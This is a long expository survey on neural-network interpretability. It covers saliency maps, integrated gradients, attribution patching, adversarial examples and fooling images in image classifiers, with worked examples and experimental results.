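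Saliency maps are also close to the deconvolutional network, a method that Zeiler and Fergus had used to find which parts of an image excited a feature. Simonyan and co-workers showed that this method largely amounts to backpropagation, except at the ReLUs. Backpropagation blocks the signal at inactive ReLUs, whereas a deconvolutional network blocks it wherever the backward signal is negative. In the two-feature network at (2, 1), the gradient is (2, 4), but the deconvolutional rule gives (6, −8) because it lets the signal through the inactive unit h₂. The rule also gives (6, −8) at (4, 1), where h₂ is active, because its result in a network like this one does not depend on the input. The networks that Zeiler and Fergus studied also contained pooling layers, which pass on only the strongest of several neighbouring activations. Their method used the position of that activation in the given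 image, so its result did depend on the image.

### The localisation test

Simonyan and co-workers tested whether saliency maps could locate objects, using a network trained on image labels without object positions. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background colours. They then used GraphCut, a standard segmentation program, to separate the object from the background by colour, and drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object. They repeated the procedure for each of the network's five most probable classes.

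In the 2013 ImageNet challenge, this method had an error of 46.4%, while the winner, which was trained with object positions, had 29.9%. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists only these two entries for the task, so second place means little. The Oxford group's own entry from the year before is a more useful comparison, because it was trained with object positions but had an error of 50.0%. However, some of the improvement may have come from the newer entry's better type of classifier, since entries had to get the class right as well as the box.

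The result shows that large gradients tend to fall on or near the object, since the colour program would otherwise have started from the wrong pixels. It is weaker evidence that the maps explain predictions, because the colour program helped locate the object and a map scores well for marking the object whether or not the network relied on it. If a network recognised boats mainly by the water, an accurate explanation would mark the water and score badly.

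### Scores or probabilities

The Oxford group used scores because a fall in the other classes' scores is enough to raise a class's probability. When they maximised the probability instead, the class images were less clear. Scores also help with saliency maps because softmax cannot saturate them. This is still a reason to use them. *GAUGE* (2026), for example, uses the predicted class's score because the gradient of that class's negative log-probability shrinks as the model becomes certain.

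There is a serious objection to scores, however. As Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show, the derivative of a class probability with respect to a feature x is

∂p_c/∂x = p_c (∂s_c/∂x − Σ pᵢ ∂sᵢ/∂x)

The sum is the average derivative of the class scores, weighted by the class probabilities. If brightening a pixel raises every class score at the same rate, the bracket is zero and no probability changes. The saliency map for a single score may still mark that pixel as the most important in the image.

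Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) generalise this argument in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the input to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change the scores' gradients arbitrarily. For example, adding 1,000 times the brightness of a corner pixel to every score would make the saliency maps of all classes highlight that corner without changing the classifier's predictions.

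Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that saliency maps look sensible because a class score also behaves like the logarithm of a probability density over images of that class, up to a constant, and training happens to bring this density close to the real one. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Training the network to improve the match made its gradients clearer, and worsening the match had the opposite effect. The accuracy of one network trained to improve the match fell from 78% to 72%. On this view, the class images of Simonyan and co-workers are peaks of the density, so they may show what is likely in an image of a class under the network's density without showing how the network tells classes apart.

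The choice between score and probability also affects later methods. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches saliency maps, but notes that they tend to be noisy and goes on to Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late convolutional layer to make a coarser map. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives the example of a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog. When Grad-CAM is applied to the cat class, it also highlights the dog if it uses the score, but not if it uses the probability. Lerma and Lucas recommend scores for methods prone to vanishing gradients and probabilities for most others. When the user can name a specific alternative, using the difference between the two class scores avoids both problems, because a function added to both scores cancels out and the softmax does not flatten the difference. The result explains why the network preferred one class to the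 other.

### Saturation inside the network

Using scores removes only the saturation caused by the final function. A network with a single ReLU can still saturate. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature receives no credit for the change from 0 to 1. The Hessian cannot help because the second derivative is also zero.

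The same researchers had already tested GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, for this effect in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016). They took 30 photographs and raised the brightness of each from black to its normal level. The probability of the predicted class levelled off in every case, usually by the time the brightness reached about 20% of normal. The class scores and the activations in intermediate layers also levelled off. In one photograph, which the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966. These were gradients of the probability, so the example does not directly test Simonyan's maps, but the levelling of the class scores suggests that those maps can have the same weakness.

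Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature. In the ReLU example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5 and x has changed by 2, so x receives a credit of 1, the full change in the function. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found that the saturated parts of the path, where the output barely changes, still contribute disproportionately to the credits.

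Walter, Webb and Gillet (2024), in *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features*, applied integrated gradients to mutagenicity prediction, with a better check than in the 2009 experiment. They trained a network on labels from a rule-based program that also identifies the atoms responsible for each label. For compounds that the network correctly called mutagenic, the method usually ranked those atoms highest. The median area under the ROC curve was 0.964, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The area was at least 0.8 for about 82% of compounds, but only 69% of the program's rules had an average that high, because a few common rules account for many of the compounds. The identified atoms explain the program's label, but the network may have relied partly on other atoms that tend to occur with them.

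Researchers meet the same problem in language models when they use gradients to estimate the importance of internal components. Attribution patching estimates how the output would change if a component had the activation it has on a different prompt. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two activations, and one backward pass covers all components. *AtP* (2024) reports that this misses important components when the softmax in the model's attention layers is saturated, and corrects the estimate by recomputing that softmax exactly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses second derivatives, as Baehrens and co-workers did at a maximum. Correcting 7% to 19% of the components in three models reduced the median error by 10% to 30%. In a GPT-2 experiment in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total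 error.

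## 2013 onwards: adversarial examples and what they show about a classifier

In 2013, the year the Oxford group introduced saliency maps, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues from Google, New York University and elsewhere published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They showed that slightly changing many pixels at once could make a network misclassify a photograph it had classified correctly, even though people could see no difference. They called these altered images adversarial examples. The group included Dumitru Erhan, who had led the 2009 work on activation maximisation.

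For an image x and a wrong label t, they looked for the smallest change r that satisfies two conditions: the network labels x + r as t, and every pixel stays within the valid range. This is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t)

where the loss is low when the network is confident in t, and c sets the cost of a larger change. The search resembles the repair to activation maximisation that keeps the result close to a given photograph, but here the aim is to reach a different class.

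Random noise of a similar size rarely changed the label, so the direction of the change mattered. An image altered to fool one network often fooled others too, including networks with a different architecture and networks trained on different images, so the weakness could not be just an accident of one network's weights. Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that misclassified images might be extremely rare and yet lie close to almost every ordinary image, as rational numbers lie close to every real number. They thought the strong nonlinearity of deep networks might make this possible.

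### The linear explanation

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument starts with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of n features. Suppose an attacker can change each feature by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every feature with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every feature with a negative weight. The score then rises by

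ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average absolute weight.

An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.05 and each pixel changes by ε = 0.25 in the direction of its weight's sign, each pixel contributes 0.0125 and the weighted sum shifts by 9.8. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is 0.0125 × √784, or 0.35. The aligned change has 28 times the effect, although both alter each pixel by the same amount.

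This ratio equals √n, so it grows with the number of features. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, it is about 388. People have little experience of spaces with so many dimensions, which may be why the result seems surprising.

In digital photographs, ε can be smaller than the precision of the data. An image file with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so such differences should not affect a classifier's output. But in a linear classifier, they add up if they all push the score in the same direction.

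### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their designers make them behave nearly linearly because this makes them easier to train. If a network is close to linear around an image, its gradient can take the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method therefore changes the image by

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the training loss for the correct label and the gradient is with respect to the pixels. The method needs one backward pass, whereas the 2013 search needed many.

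With ε = 0.25, which leaves MNIST digits readable, a softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 79.3% in the wrong labels. A maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An ε of 0.007 changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph from ImageNet.

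The group also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose confidence in a class falls towards zero as the input moves away from that class's centre. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. This fits the linear explanation, since a linear score keeps rising as the input moves in the same direction. But RBF units generalise poorly, and the group could not train deep versions that both resisted the attack and fitted the training data well.

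### Why one image fools several networks

Goodfellow and colleagues found that, as they increased ε along the direction of the gradient's sign, the wrong answers remained stable over a wide range rather than appearing only in tiny scattered pockets. If misclassified images lay in such pockets, a change that fooled one network would be unlikely to fool another. On the linear account, a change needs only to be large enough and to point roughly along the gradient of the loss, so it will also work on a second network whose gradient points in a similar direction.

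The networks also tended to make the same mistakes. When adversarial examples created for the maxout network fooled both it and the softmax classifier, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. Guessing among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%. The high agreement with softmax suggests that the maxout network had learned something close to a linear classifier. But the RBF network's agreement was also well above chance, so linearity may not explain all the shared errors.

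Combining networks gave little protection against adversarial examples. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of examples designed against the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of those designed against one member.

### Training on adversarial examples

A natural response to adversarial examples is to train the classifier on them with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to minimise the average of two losses, one on the original image and one on a version altered by the fast gradient sign method. They recomputed the altered images throughout training so that they would still fool the network as its weights changed. The error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. The error on ordinary test digits also fell slightly.

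Adding random noise to the training images did not have this effect. In two control experiments, the error on adversarial examples was 86.2% and 90.4%. The calculation with 784 pixels suggests that this is because random changes mostly cancel, so the network rarely encounters the combinations that would mislead it.

The figure of 17.9% is for a single-step attack. Researchers now usually test networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and keeps the total change to each pixel within ε. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, used 100 PGD steps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range, a normally trained network classified 0.7% of the altered images correctly, and an adversarially trained one 61.6%. On unaltered images, the adversarially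 trained network was less accurate, at 87.8% compared with 94.1% for the normally trained one. Its accuracy under attack fell to 14.2% when the researchers doubled the allowed change.

### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the shift of εmn is large only in absolute terms. The score of an ordinary image also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of shift to score stays the same. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels square and trained linear classifiers to separate threes from sevens. The attack had to change the enlarged digits as visibly as the originals. This is a good objection to the claim that high dimension alone makes classifiers vulnerable, but the adversarial shift still grows faster than the effect of random noise, which grows only with the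 square root of n.

They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, while the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half. Moving a black-sided image towards the other class turned its right half grey and then white, so by the time the classifier changed its label, a person would have done so too. Linearity is therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples, which depend on whether the classifier's weights match the differences that people see.

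Their own explanation is that the decision boundary has tilted and so lies too close to the data. Suppose two classes lie near (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the second feature is always 0 in the data. A classifier with weights (1, 0) and another with weights (1, 10) label all these points identically. But the first classifier's boundary is 1 unit from (1, 0), and the second's is only about 0.1 units away. Changing the point to (0.99, −0.1) is enough to make the second classifier misclassify it. Test accuracy cannot reveal the problem because the second feature is also 0 in the test data.

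The effect persists when data vary a little in every direction, as real data usually do. Tanay and Griffin calculated that if the variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in the other, a boundary can tilt from 10% to 90% of a right angle while changing only 0.2% of the labels. In their experiments with linear classifiers, weak regularisation, meaning a small penalty on large weights, produced the strongest adversarial examples. Their mathematical analysis does not cover deep networks.

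Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested directly whether networks are linear between an image and its adversarial version. Their algorithm finds every point at which a straight line passes from one linear region of a ReLU network to the next. The lines to adversarial images crossed many regions. For normally trained networks on one dataset, they crossed more regions per unit length than lines in random directions, with a median ratio of 1.36, although about a quarter of the ratios were below 1. The gradient along the lines to adversarial images also differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average.

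They concluded that this falsified the basic assumption of the linear explanation. It does show that these networks are not linear over the distance of an attack. However, the change in the loss depends only on the part of the gradient that lies along the attack, and the rest of the gradient can vary greatly without affecting it. The fast gradient sign method works, so the gradient at the original input must predict the useful direction fairly well. Networks trained to resist attacks are a bigger problem for Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. Attacks on these networks crossed up to five times fewer regions, whereas one would expect robust networks to be less linear if excessive linearity were the cause.

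### Predictive features that people do not see

The linear explanation describes how small changes add up, but not why a network would learn weights that make it vulnerable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that a network learns such weights because they help it classify the training data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to the image. Some features are useful but not robust.

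Suppose a classifier uses two features, each with a bell-shaped distribution within each class. The first averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. On its own, the first feature predicts the class correctly 84% of the time and the second 98%, so a classifier trained for accuracy should rely mainly on the second. But lowering the second feature by 0.4 turns a typical positive value into a typical negative one, while lowering the first by 0.4 has little effect.

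To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrongly labelled. For each CIFAR-10 image, they chose a class at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. For example, a picture that people see as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. The new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

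The visible content of the training images could not have taught the network this, since it had almost no connection with the labels. The alterations may have carried a little information of the visible kind, so the group also ran a harder version in which all the images of each class got the same wrong label. The visible content then pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network still got 43.7% of the test photographs right. Crawford and colleagues repeated both experiments and obtained 62.0% in the first and 33.4% in the second.

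These results are strong evidence that adversarial changes can contain real information about the classes. They also offer another explanation of transfer, which is that networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features, so changing those features fools all of them. Architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with examples made for the original network, which supports this explanation.

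Some adversarial examples do not work this way. Following an idea of Preetum Nakkiran's, Crawford and colleagues created examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way from different random starting weights. Training on these examples gave accuracies of only 11.3% and 7.8%, close to guessing. Random crops, flips and similar changes restored the original label in about 86% of cases, compared with 4.5% for ordinary adversarial examples. These examples seem to be real bugs, specific to one set of weights.

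To estimate how common such bugs are, the researchers measured how much an attack on one network changed the average output of four others, and divided this by the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes. With changes of up to 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks on a normal network affected the other networks less than a tenth as much as a real change of class. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. Small attacks therefore often exploit bugs, while larger ones mostly exploit features that the networks share.

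The shared features are the harder problem for anyone trying to explain a prediction, because if a network relies on patterns that people cannot recognise, an accurate explanation will look like noise. Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods which make explanations look clearer by favouring smooth or natural images hide information that the network uses. In their view, researchers must change how they train the network to get explanations that are both accurate and meaningful to people.

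### Superposition

Two recent papers look for a cause of adversarial examples in how networks store information. A layer can represent more features than it has units if each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space and the directions are not all at right angles. Researchers call this superposition. It fits the 2013 paper, in which Szegedy and colleagues found no distinction between single high-level units and random combinations of units.

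The drawback is interference. Suppose a layer with two units represents three features by directions 120 degrees apart. If their amounts are a₁, a₂ and a₃, a later layer that reads the first feature obtains

a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃

In ordinary images most features are absent, so the error is usually small. But an attacker can raise a₂ and a₃ by 0.2 each, which makes the first feature seem 0.2 weaker without changing its actual amount. With hundreds of features, these errors can add up, much as small pixel changes do in the linear explanation.

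Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for the robust versions of ResNet18, as one would expect if those versions had less superposition.

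In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted the best attack on small linear networks from the angles between the class directions. The changes that PGD found were close to these predictions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had enough dimensions to keep all the classes at right angles, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Whether an attack on one network worked on another also depended on the angles. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the data left the arrangement of features open and networks arranged them differently, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

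The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer and predicted how attacks would affect the classes not directly involved. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89, but with ten dimensions it was only 0.16. Strong weight decay raised the correlation by making the network use fewer dimensions. Superposition is therefore sufficient to cause adversarial examples, but the researchers do not claim that it is necessary.

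The superposition explanation is also compatible with parts of the others. Near-linearity lets an attacker find a harmful direction with one gradient, and interference helps determine which directions are harmful. It differs from the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a feature's fragility depends on the data and the allowed changes. If superposition is the cause, the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each network stores it.

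### Why robust networks have more legible gradients

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that adversarial training made the first-layer weights of their maxout network easier to interpret. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Dimitris Tsipras and others observed a similar effect in 2018, when they found that the input gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people. A picture of a normal network's raw gradient is often mostly noise, while a robust network's gradient tends to follow the edges and shapes of the object.

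The example with two features shows one possible reason. The most accurate linear classifier divides each feature's average by its variance, which gives weights of 1/1 = 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20. These weights are also its gradient. The direction from one class average to the other is (1, 0.2), so the gradient is about 76 degrees away from the difference that a person would see. For two bell-shaped classes like these, Ilyas and colleagues proved that robust training in effect replaces each variance v with

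v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ depends on the size of the allowed attack. With λ = 1, the variances become about 2.62 and 1.11, and the weights 0.38 and 0.18. The gradient is now only 14 degrees from the difference between the class averages. The boundary is also about four times as far from a typical example, but accuracy falls from 99% to 86%.

Christian Etmann and others gave a more direct geometric argument in 2019. If a linear classifier has no bias, the distance from an image x to the boundary is

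|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos(angle between w and x)|

For an image of a given norm, the gradient w therefore aligns more closely with the image or its negative when the boundary is farther away. So the gradient of a robust classifier should look more like the image. The relation is exact only for linear classifiers, and nonlinearity weakens it in real networks.

In 2023, Suraj Srinivas and others attributed the effect to a property they called off-manifold robustness. Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible images, and most small changes to a photograph, such as adding noise, lead away from that part. If a network hardly reacts to those changes, its derivatives in those directions are close to zero. The gradient then consists mainly of changes that could turn one natural image into another, which people can recognise. Gorton and Lewis suggest that reduced superposition is another reason,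 because it lets a unit represent a single concept with less interference from others.

A gradient that is easier to read is not necessarily a more accurate explanation, because a noisy gradient can correctly describe a network that relies on fragile features. Adversarial training produces a different network, and the clearer gradient explains that network's predictions, not those of the original. If the robust network is the one in use, its users do benefit, because it relies less on patterns they cannot see.

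### What an adversarial example explains about one prediction

An adversarial example shows, for a single prediction, a similar input that receives a different label. This is also the basic idea of counterfactual explanations, which the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, with Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, proposed in 2017 for automated decisions. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that its model would have approved the loan if their income had been £5,000 higher, which the applicant can understand without knowing how the model works.

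The search for an adversarial example can be almost the same as the search for a counterfactual explanation. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the closest image with a chosen label, and a counterfactual explanation describes the closest input with the desired outcome. But a useful counterfactual should be a case that could really occur, and it should preferably change only a few features, so that a person can understand it or act on it. An adversarial change to a photograph usually alters thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. It shows that the prediction is fragile, but not what would have to be different in the scene for the prediction to change.

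The closest input also depends on how we measure distance. At the input (2, 1), the network from the first section has a score of 6 and a gradient of (2, 4). Suppose it outputs "yes" when the score is above 5. If we measure distance in a straight line, the closest input on the boundary is (1.9, 0.8). If we add up the absolute changes, it is (2, 0.75), which changes only the second feature. If we count only the largest single change, as in the fast gradient sign method, it is about (1.83, 0.83), which changes both features by the same amount. All three answers are correct, but a reader could draw different conclusions about which feature matters.

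None of these inputs shows how much each feature contributed to the original score. Consider a classifier with the score

s = 5 min(x₁, 1) + x₂

which answers "yes" when s is at least 5. At x₁ = 3, x₂ = 0.1, the score is 5.1, and the first feature supplies 5 of it. The smallest change that reverses the decision lowers x₂ by just over 0.1 and leaves x₁ alone, because x₁ would have to fall by more than 2 to have the same effect. Someone who saw only the adversarial example would learn that x₂ could change the answer, but not that x₁ had provided nearly all the support for it.

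## 2014 to 2016: fooling images and realistic synthetic images

An adversarial example is made by slightly changing an ordinary image. In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues instead generated images from scratch, searching for any that a network would assign to a chosen class with high confidence, meaning a high softmax probability. They hoped the results would be recognisable, but most looked like television static or abstract patterns. They called these fooling images.

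### Evolving an image for every class

The group mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, MAP-Elites, which needs the network's output probabilities but not its gradient. The algorithm stores the best image so far for each class. In each round, it picks a stored image at random, makes a randomly altered copy and runs the copy through the network. If the copy gets a higher probability for some class than that class's stored image, the copy replaces that image. An altered copy of one class's image can replace the image stored for another class, so progress on one class can help with another.

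The group represented images in two ways. The direct encoding stores separate numbers for each pixel, which start as random noise and mutate independently. The other encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Mutations change the network, so a single mutation can alter the whole picture. Passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell-shaped function, for example, makes the picture symmetrical, and using a sine function makes it repeat. CPPNs can produce recognisable pictures, as people had already shown on the website PicBreeder, where they evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked.

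On MNIST digits, the group tested LeNet, a small convolutional network with an error rate of 0.94%. With both encodings, LeNet's median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, but the images did not look like digits. CPPN images for the digit 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those for 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

For ImageNet, they used a version of AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network. The direct encoding did much worse here, with a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it reached at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. The network's median confidence on real photographs that it classified correctly was 86.7%, so a user could not pick out the CPPN images by looking for low confidence.

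Gradient ascent also produced fooling images. The group started from the average of the ImageNet photographs plus a little noise, then followed the gradient of a class probability until that probability reached 99.99%. These images were mostly unrecognisable too, but they looked different from the evolved ones.

### What the images share with their classes

Many of the CPPN images make some sense once the viewer knows the label. The "baseball" image has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" image has a grid of buttons. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people chose the network's label over a random one 74% of the time. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes such agreement largely to superficial cues like colour and to the small number of labels people could choose from.

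Many images also repeat one element over and over. To test whether this was just a side effect of the CPPN encoding, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. In many images the network's confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. The group concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. They argued that a network that had learned the structure of a fox should become less confident when an image contains many pairs of ears. The test shows that repetition does not count against a class, but the network could still have learned something about structure, and the group later changed its view.

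Some of the images fooled other networks as well. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, 64.4% of the images evolved on the first got the same label from the second, but both networks were at least 99% confident in only 6.1% of cases. About a fifth of the images kept their label between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures. That is far more than the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so the images partly reflect features that different networks share, though much of what raises the confidence is specific to one network. Averaging the outputs of three architectures did not prevent fooling, as evolution still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 classes.

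### Retraining on fooling images

An obvious remedy is to add a class for fooling images and train a new network. On MNIST, the group did this with 6,000 fooling images, then repeatedly evolved images to fool the newest network, added 1,000 of them to the training set, and trained another network. The networks' median confidence in the evolved images dipped in some rounds, to as low as 72.5%, but it was 99.15% for the fifteenth network, when fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

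On ImageNet, a single round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The group suspected that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. They then showed the retrained network 70 recognisable CPPN images from PicBreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had therefore learned to detect the style of CPPN images in general rather than images without meaning. A search with another encoding might still have fooled it.

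### Why a classifier can be confident about nonsense

Nguyen and colleagues attributed their results to the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model learns p(class | x), the probability of each class given the input x. It can separate the classes without representing what a typical member of a class looks like. A generative model also represents p(x), a measure of how common inputs like x are.

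Suppose each input is a single number, and there are two equally common classes. Both have bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on 1 and the other on −1. The correct probability of the positive class is then

p(positive | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

At x = 1, a typical positive example, this gives 0.88. At x = 10 it gives more than 0.99999999, although neither class would ever produce that value in practice. The classifier is still correct, because if the input must belong to one of the two classes, the positive class is far more likely. Only p(x) would show that the input is implausible. In an image space of many thousands of dimensions, the region assigned to a class can be far larger than the part that contains real examples.

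The group thought that generative models might be harder to fool, but the ones available at the time could not handle ImageNet. Goodfellow and colleagues got a discouraging result on the related problem of adversarial examples, when a generative model of MNIST digits misclassified 97.5% of them.

### A simpler way to make fooling images

In an appendix to their paper on adversarial examples, Goodfellow and colleagues replied that evolving fooling images was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. They gave 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to classifiers trained on MNIST. A maxout network assigned a probability above 50% to some digit for 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those cases. A softmax classifier without hidden layers did the same for 59.8% of them, so the problem is not limited to deep networks. A radial basis function network, whose confidence falls with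 distance from the training data, never assigned any digit a probability above 50%. This fits their linear explanation of adversarial examples. However, half the pixel values in such noise are negative, while those of digits lie between 0 and 1, so no scanned digit could resemble the test images.

Fooling a network into predicting a particular class is harder, because networks assign noise to some classes far more often than others. Of the noise images that the maxout network mistook for digits, it classified 45.3% as fives and none as eights. The group therefore added one gradient step towards the desired class. On CIFAR-10, this succeeded in 75.3% of attempts on average, but in only 24.7% for aeroplanes, the hardest class.

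They concluded that the rich structure of the evolved images came from the search procedure, since images without such structure fool networks just as well. The stripes and symmetry probably do come from the CPPN encoding. But the encoding is the same for every class, so details specific to one class, such as the red stitching in the baseball image and the buttons in the remote control image, must depend on the network.

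Later experiments on ImageNet support the claim that images don't need structure to fool a network. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the evolutionary searches on AlexNet and obtained similar medians, 25.89% for the direct encoding and 90.81% for CPPNs. With about six times as many trial images per class, the direct encoding reached 99.91%. The low figure from 2014 therefore seems to result from a short search rather than from resistance to unstructured images.

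They also tried a much simpler search. It starts with a black image, repeatedly sets one colour channel of a random pixel to a random value, and keeps each change that raises the probability of the target class. After 50,000 attempts per class, the median confidence was 96.85% for AlexNet, 98.02% for the deeper convolutional network ResNet-50 and 99.61% for ViT-B/16, a transformer. The median share of changed pixels was 2.35% for AlexNet, 1.25% for ResNet-50 and 3.62% for ViT-B/16, so a typical image was almost entirely black.

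Gupta and colleagues then retrained the three classifiers with an extra class for fooling images. The CPPN search still reached a median of 83.97% on AlexNet, a much smaller drop than in 2014. The two results do not conflict, because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, whereas the 2014 experiment trained a whole new network.

### Image priors

Fooling images are a problem for activation maximisation, because a search for the input that most excites a unit can end in static that tells people nothing. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, argued that this was not hopeless and that earlier image priors, such as the penalty on the norm that the Oxford group had used, might simply have been too weak. They alternated each step of gradient ascent with an operation r that makes the image a little more natural:

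x ← r(x + η × gradient of the activation)

where η is the step size. They combined four such operations. One shrinks all pixel values slightly, to prevent a few extreme pixels from dominating. Another blurs the image, which removes fine, rapidly alternating patterns. A third sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero, so that unimportant areas stay empty. The last does the same to pixels that contribute little to the activation. Measuring each contribution exactly would take one run of the network per pixel, so they estimated it by multiplying the pixel's values by their derivatives.

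They tentatively explained why the gradient favours fine patterns. In the first layer, the five filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. To use both kinds of information, the second layer may need larger weights on the fine filters. Backpropagation multiplies by those weights, so the gradient would contain too much fine detail.

The group tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four by looking at the results. For the "gorilla" unit, one combination gave coarse shapes, another fine detail, and another a few outlines. The unit was the same each time, so these differences come from the prior. Features that appear in all four versions are better evidence about the unit. Some synthetic beetles also had coherent structure over more than 100 pixels. Blurring only links nearby pixels, so this structure probably came from the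 network. This is evidence against the 2014 conclusion that networks ignore the overall structure of objects.

### The most likely image of a class

Montavon and colleagues describe the general form of such searches as maximising

log p(class | x) + log p(x)

The first term comes from the classifier, and the second from a separate model of natural images, which they call an expert. By Bayes' rule,

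p(x | class) = p(class | x) × p(x) / p(class)

and p(class) does not depend on x. The image that maximises the sum is therefore the most likely image of that class, if both models are accurate. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues had found that clamped sampling and activation maximisation can disagree partly because of p(x). Adding log p(x) to the objective removes that cause of disagreement.

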